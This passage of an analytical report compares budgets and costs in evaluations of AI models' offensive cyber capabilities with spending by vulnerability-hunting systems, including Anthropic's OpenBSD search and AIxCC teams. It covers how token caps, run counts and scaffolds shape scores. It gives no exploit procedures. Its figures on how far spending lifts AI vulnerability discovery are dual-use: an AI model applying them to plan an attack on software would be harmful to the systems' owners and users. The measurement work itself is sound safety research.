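AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It says some already do, but the practice isn't consistent. The published protocols show the same inconsistency. AISI and Kassianik et al. state their caps clearly. Anthropic's May post gives a cap for two of its three benchmarks, and OpenAI's card mentions a token cap for ExploitGym but doesn't give its size in the text.

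To interpret a score, readers need to know the cap, how many attempts were made, whether the score is an average or the best result, and how many failed attempts hit the cap. Evaluators normally have this information in their logs.

The table lists the main limits in their original units. A dash means that the account named gives no figure.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Cap per run | Attempts per task |
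|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: time-horizon series | Self-contained cyber tasks of up to 12 expert hours | 2.5 million tokens | — |
| McFadyen and colleagues: AISI's capture-the-flag suite | 71 | 50 million tokens, with compaction | 5 |
| AISI and McFadyen and colleagues: The Last Ones | One range with 32 steps | Up to 100 million tokens, with compaction | 10 at AISI; 5 in McFadyen and colleagues |
| AISI on Irregular's private challenges | A selection | 1,000 turns, with a method similar to compaction | — |
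| Kassianik and colleagues: Cybench | 39 | $2.10 for most models, with compaction | 3 |
| harshitrathod on Anthropic: Cybench | 35 | — | 10 |
| hugobowne on Anthropic: CyberGym | 1,507 | — | 1 |
| hugobowne on Anthropic: Firefox 147 | 50 crash categories | — | 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues: ExploitBench | 41 | 300 turns | 3 in each of two variants |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench | 41 | — | 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues: ExploitGym | 898 | 2 hours | — |
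| OpenAI: ExploitGym | 869 | A token cap of unstated size; no time limit | — |
| Cheng and colleagues: SCONE-bench | 12 | — | 8 |
| OpenAI: SRE-Bench | 262 | — | Results for 1 and for 4 |
| OpenAI: expert-supervised searches | A browser and a kernel | —; successful runs took 41 hours in total and under 12 hours | — |

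## Putting engineered systems and evaluation runs on one scale

Limits in tokens, turns and hours are hard to compare with a company's bill for searching a program, but we can convert most of them to dollars:

dollars per run × runs per target = dollars per target

Here, a target means one program for a team that searches software and one task for an evaluator. Single runs cost similar amounts on both sides, about $10 on average in AISI's larger tests and up to $20 in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. But Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, while evaluators usually make between one and ten on each task. All conversions are arithmetic on published figures and cover only model use unless stated otherwise.

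### From published figures to dollars per target

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five runs per task from AISI's tests with the same limit. If those runs had the same average and maximum costs, each task cost about $50 on average and always less than $300. All 71 tasks would then cost about $3,550 per model.

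Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on its easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. AISI's account doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a cost per target.

The Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues were much cheaper. The $42.47 cost for GPT-5.5 appears to cover 117 runs, three on each of 39 challenges, which works out to $0.36 per run and $1.09 per challenge. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives $0.81 per run and $2.43 per challenge.

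Team Atlanta, which built an engineered system for the AI Cyber Challenge, spent $29,400 on models for 53 challenge projects, or $555 per project. By the same calculation, Trail of Bits spent $398 per project, and 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing, spent only $21. Nobody has published how many runs Team Atlanta's agents made, so its cost per run can't be calculated.

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or less than $20 per run. Its several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000, which is about $33 per run if there were 300 and $11 if there were 900. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure of about $4,000 for several hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 to write browser exploits. If "several hundred" again means 300 to 900, each attempt cost about $4 to $13.

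One recent evaluation, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), resembles a search of real software. Agents received one component of the Windows kernel at a time, without source code or hints, and had to cause every distinct crash they could. Seven models worked on 12 components, and each attempt ended after 3 million output tokens. Each attempt, called a "campaign" in the study, counts as a single run here because it is one agent working on one target. The 84 runs cost $26,023 and took 2,030 hours, or about $310 and 24 hours each.

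| Search or test | Dollars per run | Runs per target | Dollars per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues: Cybench, GPT-5.5 | $0.36 | 3 | $1.09 |
| Kassianik and colleagues: Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.81 | 3 | $2.43 |
| AISI's run costs with McFadyen and colleagues' number of runs: 50 million tokens | About $10; maximum under $60 | 5 | About $50; maximum under $300 |
| AISI on Irregular: 1,000 turns | Under $1 to nearly $100 | Not published | Unknown |
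| Kim, Lee and colleagues: Windows kernel, 3 million output tokens | $310 | 1 per model | $310 per model |
| Zhang and colleagues on 42-b3yond-6ug | Unknown | Not published | $21 |
| Zhang and colleagues on Team Atlanta | Unknown | Not published | $555 |
| Carlini and colleagues: FFmpeg | $11 to $33 | Several hundred | About $10,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues: OpenBSD | Up to $20 | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 |

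### Most of the gap is in the number of runs

Anthropic spent up to 400 times as much on OpenBSD as AISI spends on an average task in its tests ($20,000 compared with $50). The factor of 400 comes from a cost per run that was twice as high and 200 times as many runs.

Anthropic's own tests show the same contrast. Carlini and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about 1,000 open-source repositories, and is graded on the worst crash it can produce. The OpenBSD search used a thousand runs on one program, while the benchmark uses seven times as many in total but only about seven per repository. At $20 per run, the benchmark would cost about $140,000, though Anthropic hasn't published the actual cost. An evaluator can thus spend more in total than a search team but far less on each program, because an average over many programs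 is a better measure of a model than a long search of one.

Smaller benchmarks also spread their budgets over many attempts. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in the business logic of real applications, allows 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Its 1,584 attempts can cost at most $7,920 in total, less than half of Anthropic's upper figure for OpenBSD alone.

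However, each agent in the thousand OpenBSD runs focused on a different file. If we treat each file as a target, OpenBSD got roughly one run per target, fewer than the five in AISI's tests. We can therefore learn little from these runs about how often the model would find a given flaw if it examined the same file repeatedly.

Team Atlanta's lead over the evaluations is smaller and less certain. It spent 11 times as much per project as AISI's tests cost per task ($555 against $50), but it may not have used more tokens. The competition logs record at least 4.73 billion tokens for the team, or 89 million per project, while five AISI runs can use up to 250 million. We can't tell which side used more, because the logs are incomplete and AISI's agents don't always reach their limit. Team Atlanta paid about $6 per million recorded tokens, while an AISI run that uses all 50 million costs less than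 $1.20 per million, so much of the elevenfold gap may come from the price of tokens.

Some engineered systems spend less per target than evaluations do. 42-b3yond-6ug's $21 per project is under half of AISI's $50 per task. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites RepoAudit, a tool that audits whole code repositories for an average of $2.54 and 0.44 hours per project. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average model cost of about $0.09 per package for a pipeline that checks packages written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. That pipeline looks for only four kinds of flaw, so it doesn't need to explore a package as freely as Anthropic's agents explored OpenBSD.

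The Windows tests are the opposite exception, an evaluation with very expensive runs. Claude Opus 5's 12 runs cost $9,788, or $816 each, which is more than Team Atlanta's average model bill for a project. At Opus 5's list price of $25 per million, 3 million output tokens cost $75, so input must have accounted for over $700 of each run's cost. At the ordinary input price of $5 per million, that would buy almost 150 million tokens, three times AISI's limit for input and output combined. Cached input is cheaper, so with heavy caching the total could be many times higher.

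### How tighter caps widen the gap

Most published evaluations stop much earlier than the Windows tests. In their comparison of benchmarks, Kim, Lee and colleagues list step limits of 75 for SEC-bench and 100 for CyberGym, where agents must reproduce known flaws. FuzzingBrain-Bench has a time limit of half an hour, and SRE-Bench has one of six hours.

We can price these caps using the earlier hypothetical run, in which each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the model writes 500. At Claude Opus 5's prices with caching, 30 turns cost about $1.19 and 75 turns about $4.65. A limit of 2.5 million tokens stops the run after about 49 turns, which cost about $2.40. A limit of 5 million tokens, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* also tried, would allow about 70 turns for $4.20.

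The next table assumes five attempts per task for the invented runs. Its last two columns show Team Atlanta's $555 per project and Anthropic's $20,000 for OpenBSD, each divided by each evaluation's cost per target.

| Evaluation | Dollars per target | Team Atlanta's multiple | OpenBSD's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel, average for one model | $310 | 2 | 65 |
| 50 million tokens, five runs | $50 | 11 | 400 |
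| Invented run, 75 turns, five runs | $23 | 24 | 860 |
| Invented run, 2.5 million tokens, five runs | $12 | 46 | 1,700 |
| Invented run, 30 turns, five runs | $6 | 94 | 3,400 |
| Cybench, GPT-5.5, three runs | $1.09 | 510 | 18,000 |

The Cybench row, which looks the most extreme, doesn't show that GPT-5.5's budget was too small. The model solved 94% of the challenges. A run ends when the agent submits the right answer, and the average run used only 17% of the $2.10 cap. If every run had used the full amount, a challenge would have cost $6.30, and the OpenBSD multiple would have fallen from 18,000 to about 3,200.

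Capped runs therefore cost less on average than the full cap, so comparing one side's spending with the other's allowance can mislead. Team Atlanta was allowed $50,000 of model credits, or $943 per project. AISI's five runs could cost up to about $300 per task. The ratio of those maximums is about three, while the ratio of average spending is 11. Anthropic hasn't published a spending limit for OpenBSD, so only its spending is available. Even if all five AISI runs had cost the maximum, Anthropic's search would have cost up to 67 times as much.

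### A flaw that one run in a thousand finds

Suppose each run on a program independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. By the earlier formula, k runs find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^k. The costs below assume $20 per run.

| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | $100 |
| 10 | 1.0% | $200 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $20,000 |
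| 3,000 | 95% | $60,000 |

An evaluator who makes ten attempts will miss this flaw 99 times out of 100, while a team that makes a thousand will probably find it, even if both use the same model with the same limit on each run. The evaluator's ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

The true rate for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is unknown. One run out of a thousand found it, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of those runs looked at the right file. Even if all thousand had been identical attempts, a single success would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. Ten attempts would then have a 0.03% to 5% chance of finding the flaw at least once. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would probably also be too high, because Anthropic picked this flaw to write about after finding it, and equally obscure flaws that all thousand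 runs missed don't appear in the account.

A low success rate can also hide considerable skill. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 files, the model finds the flaw half the time when it examines the right file. An agent that picks a file at random would succeed in 1 run out of 2,000. Ten attempts would therefore have about a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 99.9% if the evaluator named the file.

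### Why the tasks are not equivalent

Capture-the-flag tasks remove some of the search by naming the target and guaranteeing a solution. Benchmarks built on real software can also remove some of it, though the amount varies. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents' token use on CyberGym tasks, describes one level at which the agent must find the entry point itself and another that adds a description of the vulnerability. The study's own setting gives the agent the source code, the entry point and brief notes on the input format, but the agent must still work out which operation is unsafe.

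Pesoli and colleagues argue that reproducing a known flaw is a useful regression test but a poor measure of discovery. They would rather measure how long a system takes to reach its first useful finding on a given budget. This seems right for predicting the cost of a search. Reproduction still tests an ability that a search depends on, because a model that can't recognise a flaw when led to it is unlikely to find it alone.

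Real software may also contain nothing that the agent can find. In the Windows tests, 35 of the 84 runs produced no valid bug. Only GPT-6 Sol found a bug in the Windows licensing driver, and it found just one. The three components that read disk images accounted for 75% of all findings.

Engineered systems and evaluations also count successes differently. A capture-the-flag task accepts one answer, but a team searching a program can usually count any flaw. If a program contains 40 flaws and each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each, ten runs have a 33% chance of finding at least one, compared with 1% for any particular flaw. Some evaluations also count flaws other than the intended one. *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, for example, counts a crash even if it comes from a different defect than the one in the benchmark.

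The cost per success also depends on how serious a flaw must be to count. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and Mozilla confirmed all of them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Pesoli and colleagues note that only 22 of the 112 were accepted as vulnerabilities and that 14 of those were rated high-severity. The same search therefore has 112, 22 or 14 successes, and its cost per success varies by a factor of eight. In the Windows tests, the average cost was $105 for each of the 248 findings, which include crashes with no further effect. Only 64 could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, and dividing the total cost by those 64 gives $407 each.

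Including machine time raises the cost of some systems much more than others. Team Atlanta spent $73,900 on cloud computing, which raises its total from $555 to $1,949 per project. Cloud computing raises 42-b3yond-6ug's total from $21 to $751. Kim, Lee and colleagues also leave out the cost of their virtual machines and of the model that judged the reports. Omitting the machines probably matters much less in their case. At an assumed 20 cents an hour for each of the two machines an agent used, 2,030 hours would add about $800, or 3% of the model bill.

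The dollar figures come from different models at different prices. The competition took place in mid-2025, AISI's study of larger budgets used models from up to November 2025, and the OpenBSD search used a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Costs varied widely even within the Windows tests, where every model had the same limit on output tokens. The 12 runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $208 and found 19 bugs. Claude Opus 5's runs cost 47 times as much and found 56. GPT-6 Sol found 116 for $4,318, less than half of what Opus 5 cost. A larger bill can therefore reflect either a more expensive model or a longer search, and separating the two requires testing the same model with different budgets.

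## What happens when the same model is given a larger budget

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a study that gave models released by the end of November 2025 up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Both older and newer models solved more tasks as the budget grew, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have wrongly shown them to be too hard for the models.

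The 8% is a rough figure. If it refers to the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in AISI's later analysis, it represents about six tasks, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 17%. Chance also affects which tasks count as late. If one of five runs solves a task, and does so after 15 million tokens, the task seems to need more than 10 million, although a few more runs might have solved it sooner. More runs could also add to the late group by solving tasks that no run has solved so far. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to measure success rates precisely.

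### Why each doubling adds about the same amount

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for risk assessment, it describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.64 doublings:

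gain per doubling = (30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

Each additional point takes more tokens than the last. Raising the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, but the same gain takes 25 million extra tokens when the budget is already 25 million. If the trend continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to succeed half the time. At the highest price AISI paid per token, one such run would cost about $790.

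The trend can't hold at every budget, because the line would reach zero at just over 1 million tokens if extended to smaller budgets and would eventually pass 100% if extended to larger ones. It describes the middle of the curve, and evaluators have to find where that middle ends for each model.

A benchmark score can rise smoothly with budget even when the chance of solving each task rises abruptly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at single tasks in two agent evaluations. They found that, on a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little from run to run. The chance of solving that task therefore climbs steeply around one budget, which differs from task to task. Suppose that, in a suite of 100 tasks, ten go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding between 1 million and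 2 million tokens, another ten between 2 million and 4 million, and so on up to 64 million. The suite's score then rises by ten points with each doubling of the budget.

The average gain per doubling is therefore a poor guide for a team that wants to search one program. Doubling the budget may be enough to find a flaw if the original budget was just short of what was needed, but it may achieve nothing if the original budget was far too small.

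The same work suggests that cheaper tests may be possible. The full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in all. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart. However, ranking models is much easier than predicting what one will do with 50 million tokens, and they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

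Studies beyond cybersecurity also point to diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but later in that range each tenfold increase in tokens brought no more improvement than the last, and often less. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, similarly assumes in its curves that an agent's score usually flattens sooner than a human's as spending rises. METR describes this as a judgement about most current tasks and says it could change.

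### Ten models on 71 tasks

McFadyen and colleagues analysed a larger set of AISI's cyber runs, covering ten models from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each of the 71 tasks five times, for a total of 355 runs per model.

AISI didn't need to repeat the test for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues noted how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then calculated the score for any smaller budget:

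score at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

A curve built this way can never fall, because a success at 5 million tokens still counts at 50 million. It is also accurate for smaller budgets only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it had only 2 million tokens might have tried the most promising idea first and done better than the curve shows. In that case, the curve would overstate the benefit of a larger budget.

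All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens by the study's definition. It takes the gain between half the cap and the full cap and converts it to points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything below one point counts as weak growth. This is an easy test to pass. Each success among 355 runs is worth 0.28 points, so two runs that succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough:

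2 × 0.28 / log₁₀(2) = 0.56 / 0.301 ≈ 1.9 points per tenfold increase

The result shows that every model had some late successes, but a model could meet the standard with very few of them.

The differences between generations are much clearer. Ranking the models by success at 50 million tokens gives nearly the same order as ranking them by release date, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Release order correlates just as strongly with how quickly scores rise with extra tokens once a model has started to solve tasks.

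McFadyen and colleagues then fitted statistical models to separate three kinds of improvement. From the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs rose by about 49 percentage points. On tasks the models could solve, the success rate rose by about 22 points, and the output tokens needed for a solution fell by about three quarters. These estimates are for tasks of average difficulty, and the first two gains were larger on harder tasks. Newer models thus need fewer tokens for the same work but still benefit more from a large budget, because they can use the remaining tokens on tasks older models couldn't solve.

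Extra tokens help much less on some other kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million also added 0.3 points, probably because the usual budget there is already large. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points (±11.0) on only twelve tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, which would explain why they help so much on cyber tasks.

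AISI's agents learned from the test when they had found the right answer, an advantage that real attackers and bug hunters may lack. Nobody has published the same cyber runs without this feedback, but McFadyen and colleagues measured its effect on the other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line much as they do in cyber tasks, it added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and they found no statistically significant effect of feedback on success.

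The advantage probably matters little for memory errors, because a crash is evidence that the agent has found something. It could matter more for flaws in a program's logic, where nothing visible happens and the agent has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

AISI keeps its tasks private, so models are unlikely to have learned the solutions in training. But this also prevents outsiders from repeating the runs or checking whether particular tasks account for the late successes.

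### How the budget changes time horizons

For the best current models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. To estimate the horizon for a given budget, AISI treats every run as if it had stopped at that budget, then fits a curve of success against the time each task takes a human expert.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar effect from a separate study by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

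| Result | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Longer horizon per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: best current models | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million | 57% |
| AISI: one recent model | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million | 4 hours at 50 million | 51% |
| The Decoder on Lyptus: GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 69% |

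The two groups used different success rates, so their horizons can't be compared directly. But both found that each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a similar amount, between half and two thirds.

The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be advancing. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at the smaller budget had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate applied to the same models, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth in a year instead of sixfold.

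AISI's explanation is that newer models gain more from extra tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly contradicts this. It finds that newer models can use larger budgets before their performance levels off, but it finds no consistent trend in how much they gain per token. It also finds plateaus among models from every release period, whereas AISI's cyber curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. The results may differ because MIRI's analysis isn't limited to cybersecurity, and performance on other benchmarks levels off much sooner.

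The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the ratio suggests. It exceeds the length of AISI's longest task, 12 hours, and AISI's earlier method couldn't estimate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap. The later method can because it penalises extreme curves, but its estimate depends partly on the size of the penalty. The 60% figure relies on the same estimates.

### When the tasks run out before the tokens

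On AISI's longest narrow tasks, the strongest models have little room to improve with a larger budget. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks on every attempt, according to AISI, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Where a model already has a perfect score, the tasks are too easy to show any benefit from more tokens.

This is hard to reconcile with the two-hour horizon that AISI later gave for the best models at the same budget. A model with that horizon should fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks longer than two hours. Failures on medium-length tasks might have lowered the fitted curve, or the six longest tasks might happen to suit these models. AISI doesn't explain the discrepancy. With so few long tasks, neither the two-hour estimate nor the perfect scores reliably predict how the models would do on other eight-hour tasks.

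The cyber ranges are long enough for the budget to matter. No model completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is almost a million per step. If each step took the same number of tokens, an agent with 2.5 million would complete two or three, and that score alone would give readers little idea that the same model could finish with a larger budget.

The 30 million comes from a few successful runs, so it is the lowest budget that has worked so far. A better model or a luckier run could need less.

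A large budget doesn't guarantee success on the ranges either. With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between 26% and 88%. It also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

AISI expects scores on the ranges to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' data support this for three of the five models they analysed on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, got stuck early, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. More tokens would probably not have helped either model much.

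AISI is building new ranges and adding active defences, which both existing ranges lack.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* gives two reasons that token use can rise. Models may take on larger tasks, or they may use more tokens on tasks of the same size. A benchmark's budget curve can reflect both, because raising the limit gives the agent more time on every task and also makes longer tasks feasible for the first time.

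AISI tried to measure the effect of task length. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a solution and compared them with the time a skilled human would take. It used 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, attempted by 11 models, and 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b

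With b = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With b = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI's own examples imply a much higher exponent. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Human time rises by a factor of 60 from a minute to an hour, so if tokens rise by a factor of 1,000, b = log(1,000) / log(60), or about 1.7. The same increase in tokens from an hour to a 40-hour week gives a b of about 1.9. Counting all 168 hours in a week lowers it to about 1.3, which is still above AISI's range.

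Most likely, the exponent applies to tokens as a function of human time, as in the formula above, and the examples are imprecise. AISI's chart plots tokens against human time, and AISI writes in the main text that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the human's time. If the exponent applied instead to human time as a function of tokens, b in the formula would lie between 1.0 and 1.4, closer to the examples.

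AISI's cyber results support that reading. Mythos Preview's solutions to the six longest tasks used at most 2.5 million tokens each, or about 310,000 per hour of expert time. If an hour-long task needed millions of tokens, it would need about as many as one that takes a person all day. The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per hour. With b = 1.7, a one-hour task would need only about 180,000 tokens.

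The horizon results point in the other direction. If b were 1, a budget 20 times as large would lengthen the horizon 20-fold. AISI found a six- to sevenfold increase, which implies a b of about 1.5 to 1.7. However, an 80% horizon requires a model to succeed reliably, while the power law uses only the cheapest success on each task. The results may differ because reliability becomes more expensive as tasks get longer.

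The power-law fit may also underestimate b because it leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If a 12-hour task needs 200 million tokens and the cap is 50 million, it never appears in the data. The long tasks that remain are those that need relatively few tokens, so the slope looks flatter than it is.

The token budget a long task needs depends heavily on the exponent, b. Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A 40-hour task then needs about 13 million if b is 0.7, 40 million if b is 1.0 and 530 million if b is 1.7. AISI's cap of 50 million would be enough in the first two cases and far too low in the third.

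### Tests with dollar caps

Kassianik and colleagues tested budgets on the public benchmark Cybench and calculated the uncertainty of each gain. To simulate a cap of $0.80, they took runs with a $2.10 cap and counted those that spent more than $0.80 as failures. They then resampled the 39 tasks many times to see how much the gain depended on the choice of tasks. The next table shows the gains with 95% intervals, and its last column converts them to gains per doubling of the cap.

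| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 1.9 |

These gains reflect prices and room for improvement as much as the models' ability to use a larger budget. Opus 4.8's average run cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.5's, so the lower cap cut off far more of its work. GPT-5.5 had already solved more than nine tenths of the tasks at $0.80, so it had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed no gain, but only because its runs had been capped below $0.80.

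The same study includes defensive tasks, in which an agent answers questions about past attacks by searching security logs. For these tasks, Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash twice, with caps of $2.10 and $4.20, instead of cutting off recorded runs. The score rose by 0.9 points with the higher cap, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9, and they conclude that extra budget did not meaningfully improve it. However, the runs with the higher cap cost less in total ($39.29) than those with the lower cap ($43.50), so the test provides little evidence about what doubled spending would achieve.

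A separate limit of 250 messages may partly explain this. It stopped eight of the 93 attempts at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one. The other attempts ended when the model submitted an answer or hit some other obstacle.

### When the scaffold matters more than the budget

AISI couldn't say how much of the gain in its March study came from the models rather than the scaffold. It argues that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, because different models in the same kind of scaffold gained different amounts. But a better scaffold might have produced the same scores with fewer tokens, or higher scores with the same number. McFadyen and colleagues also used a single, deliberately simple scaffold and regard their results as a lower bound.

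*AgentXploit* (2026) compares the two effects directly. Its benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, and an agent must trace an attack path through the code and then confirm it on the running software. OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded on 38.4% of single attempts with its default token cap and on 45.8% with four times as many tokens. That is a gain of 3.7 percentage points per doubling, somewhat less than in AISI's hypothetical example.

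The study's own system, also called AgentXploit, uses one agent to analyse the code and another to carry out the attack. It reached 59.3%, while Codex reached 46.3% with the same token cap per task. If Codex kept gaining 3.7 points per doubling, it would need about 11 times as many tokens to close the 13-point gap. The system's developers made the comparison and had more reason to tune their own agent than Codex, so the true advantage may be smaller.

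Access rules can change a score more than budget does. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of Cybench when it refused most attempts, and 87.2% in a later run by Kassianik and colleagues, after OpenAI had verified their account. The cap was $2.10 both times. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs, but none of the budget increases in these experiments came close to raising a score by 78 points.

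## Long runs, many runs and the point where spending stops paying

Anyone running agents must decide how to divide the budget among them. The experiments with larger budgets mostly measure what longer runs add, while the competition systems and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD relied more on running many agents.

### What a longer run adds and what a new run adds

A longer run lets the agent test a guess, notice a mistake and try something else without reading the code again. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money on Cybench typically paid for more exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from false starts. Some tasks need a long run. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten separate runs of 5 million would probably all stop partway through the network.

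A new run starts with none of this knowledge, which can help. An agent that misunderstands how a program works may build on the mistake for the rest of the run, and compaction can keep the wrong conclusion while dropping the evidence against it. A new run may avoid the mistake. It can also start in a different part of the code, as Anthropic's agents did when each took its own file.

Short runs also get more turns from the same number of tokens, because their histories stay short. In the earlier hypothetical run, 10 million tokens allow about 100 turns, or roughly 170 with compaction at 130,000 tokens. Ten runs of 1 million tokens get 31 turns each, or 310 in total. But each new run has to read the code and build the program again. If that takes 20 turns, the ten short runs have only 110 turns left for the search, while the long run with compaction has 150.

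### Ten short runs against one long run

McFadyen and colleagues used recorded runs on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity to work out how many tasks six models would solve if one run had the whole token budget, or if ten runs had a tenth of it each. With ten runs, a task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Total at which ten runs start to win |
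|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |

On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the agent answers questions without tools. On the other three benchmarks, it works in an environment that keeps its state between turns, including files it has written and programs it has built. Parallel runs helped least on these three. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is especially small, amounting to two extra solutions across twelve tasks and six models.

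The last column suggests why. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when each had at least 2.3 million tokens. With fewer tokens, too few runs finished.

Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is rough because it rests on only six models and twelve FrontierMath tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that newer models make better use of a long run.

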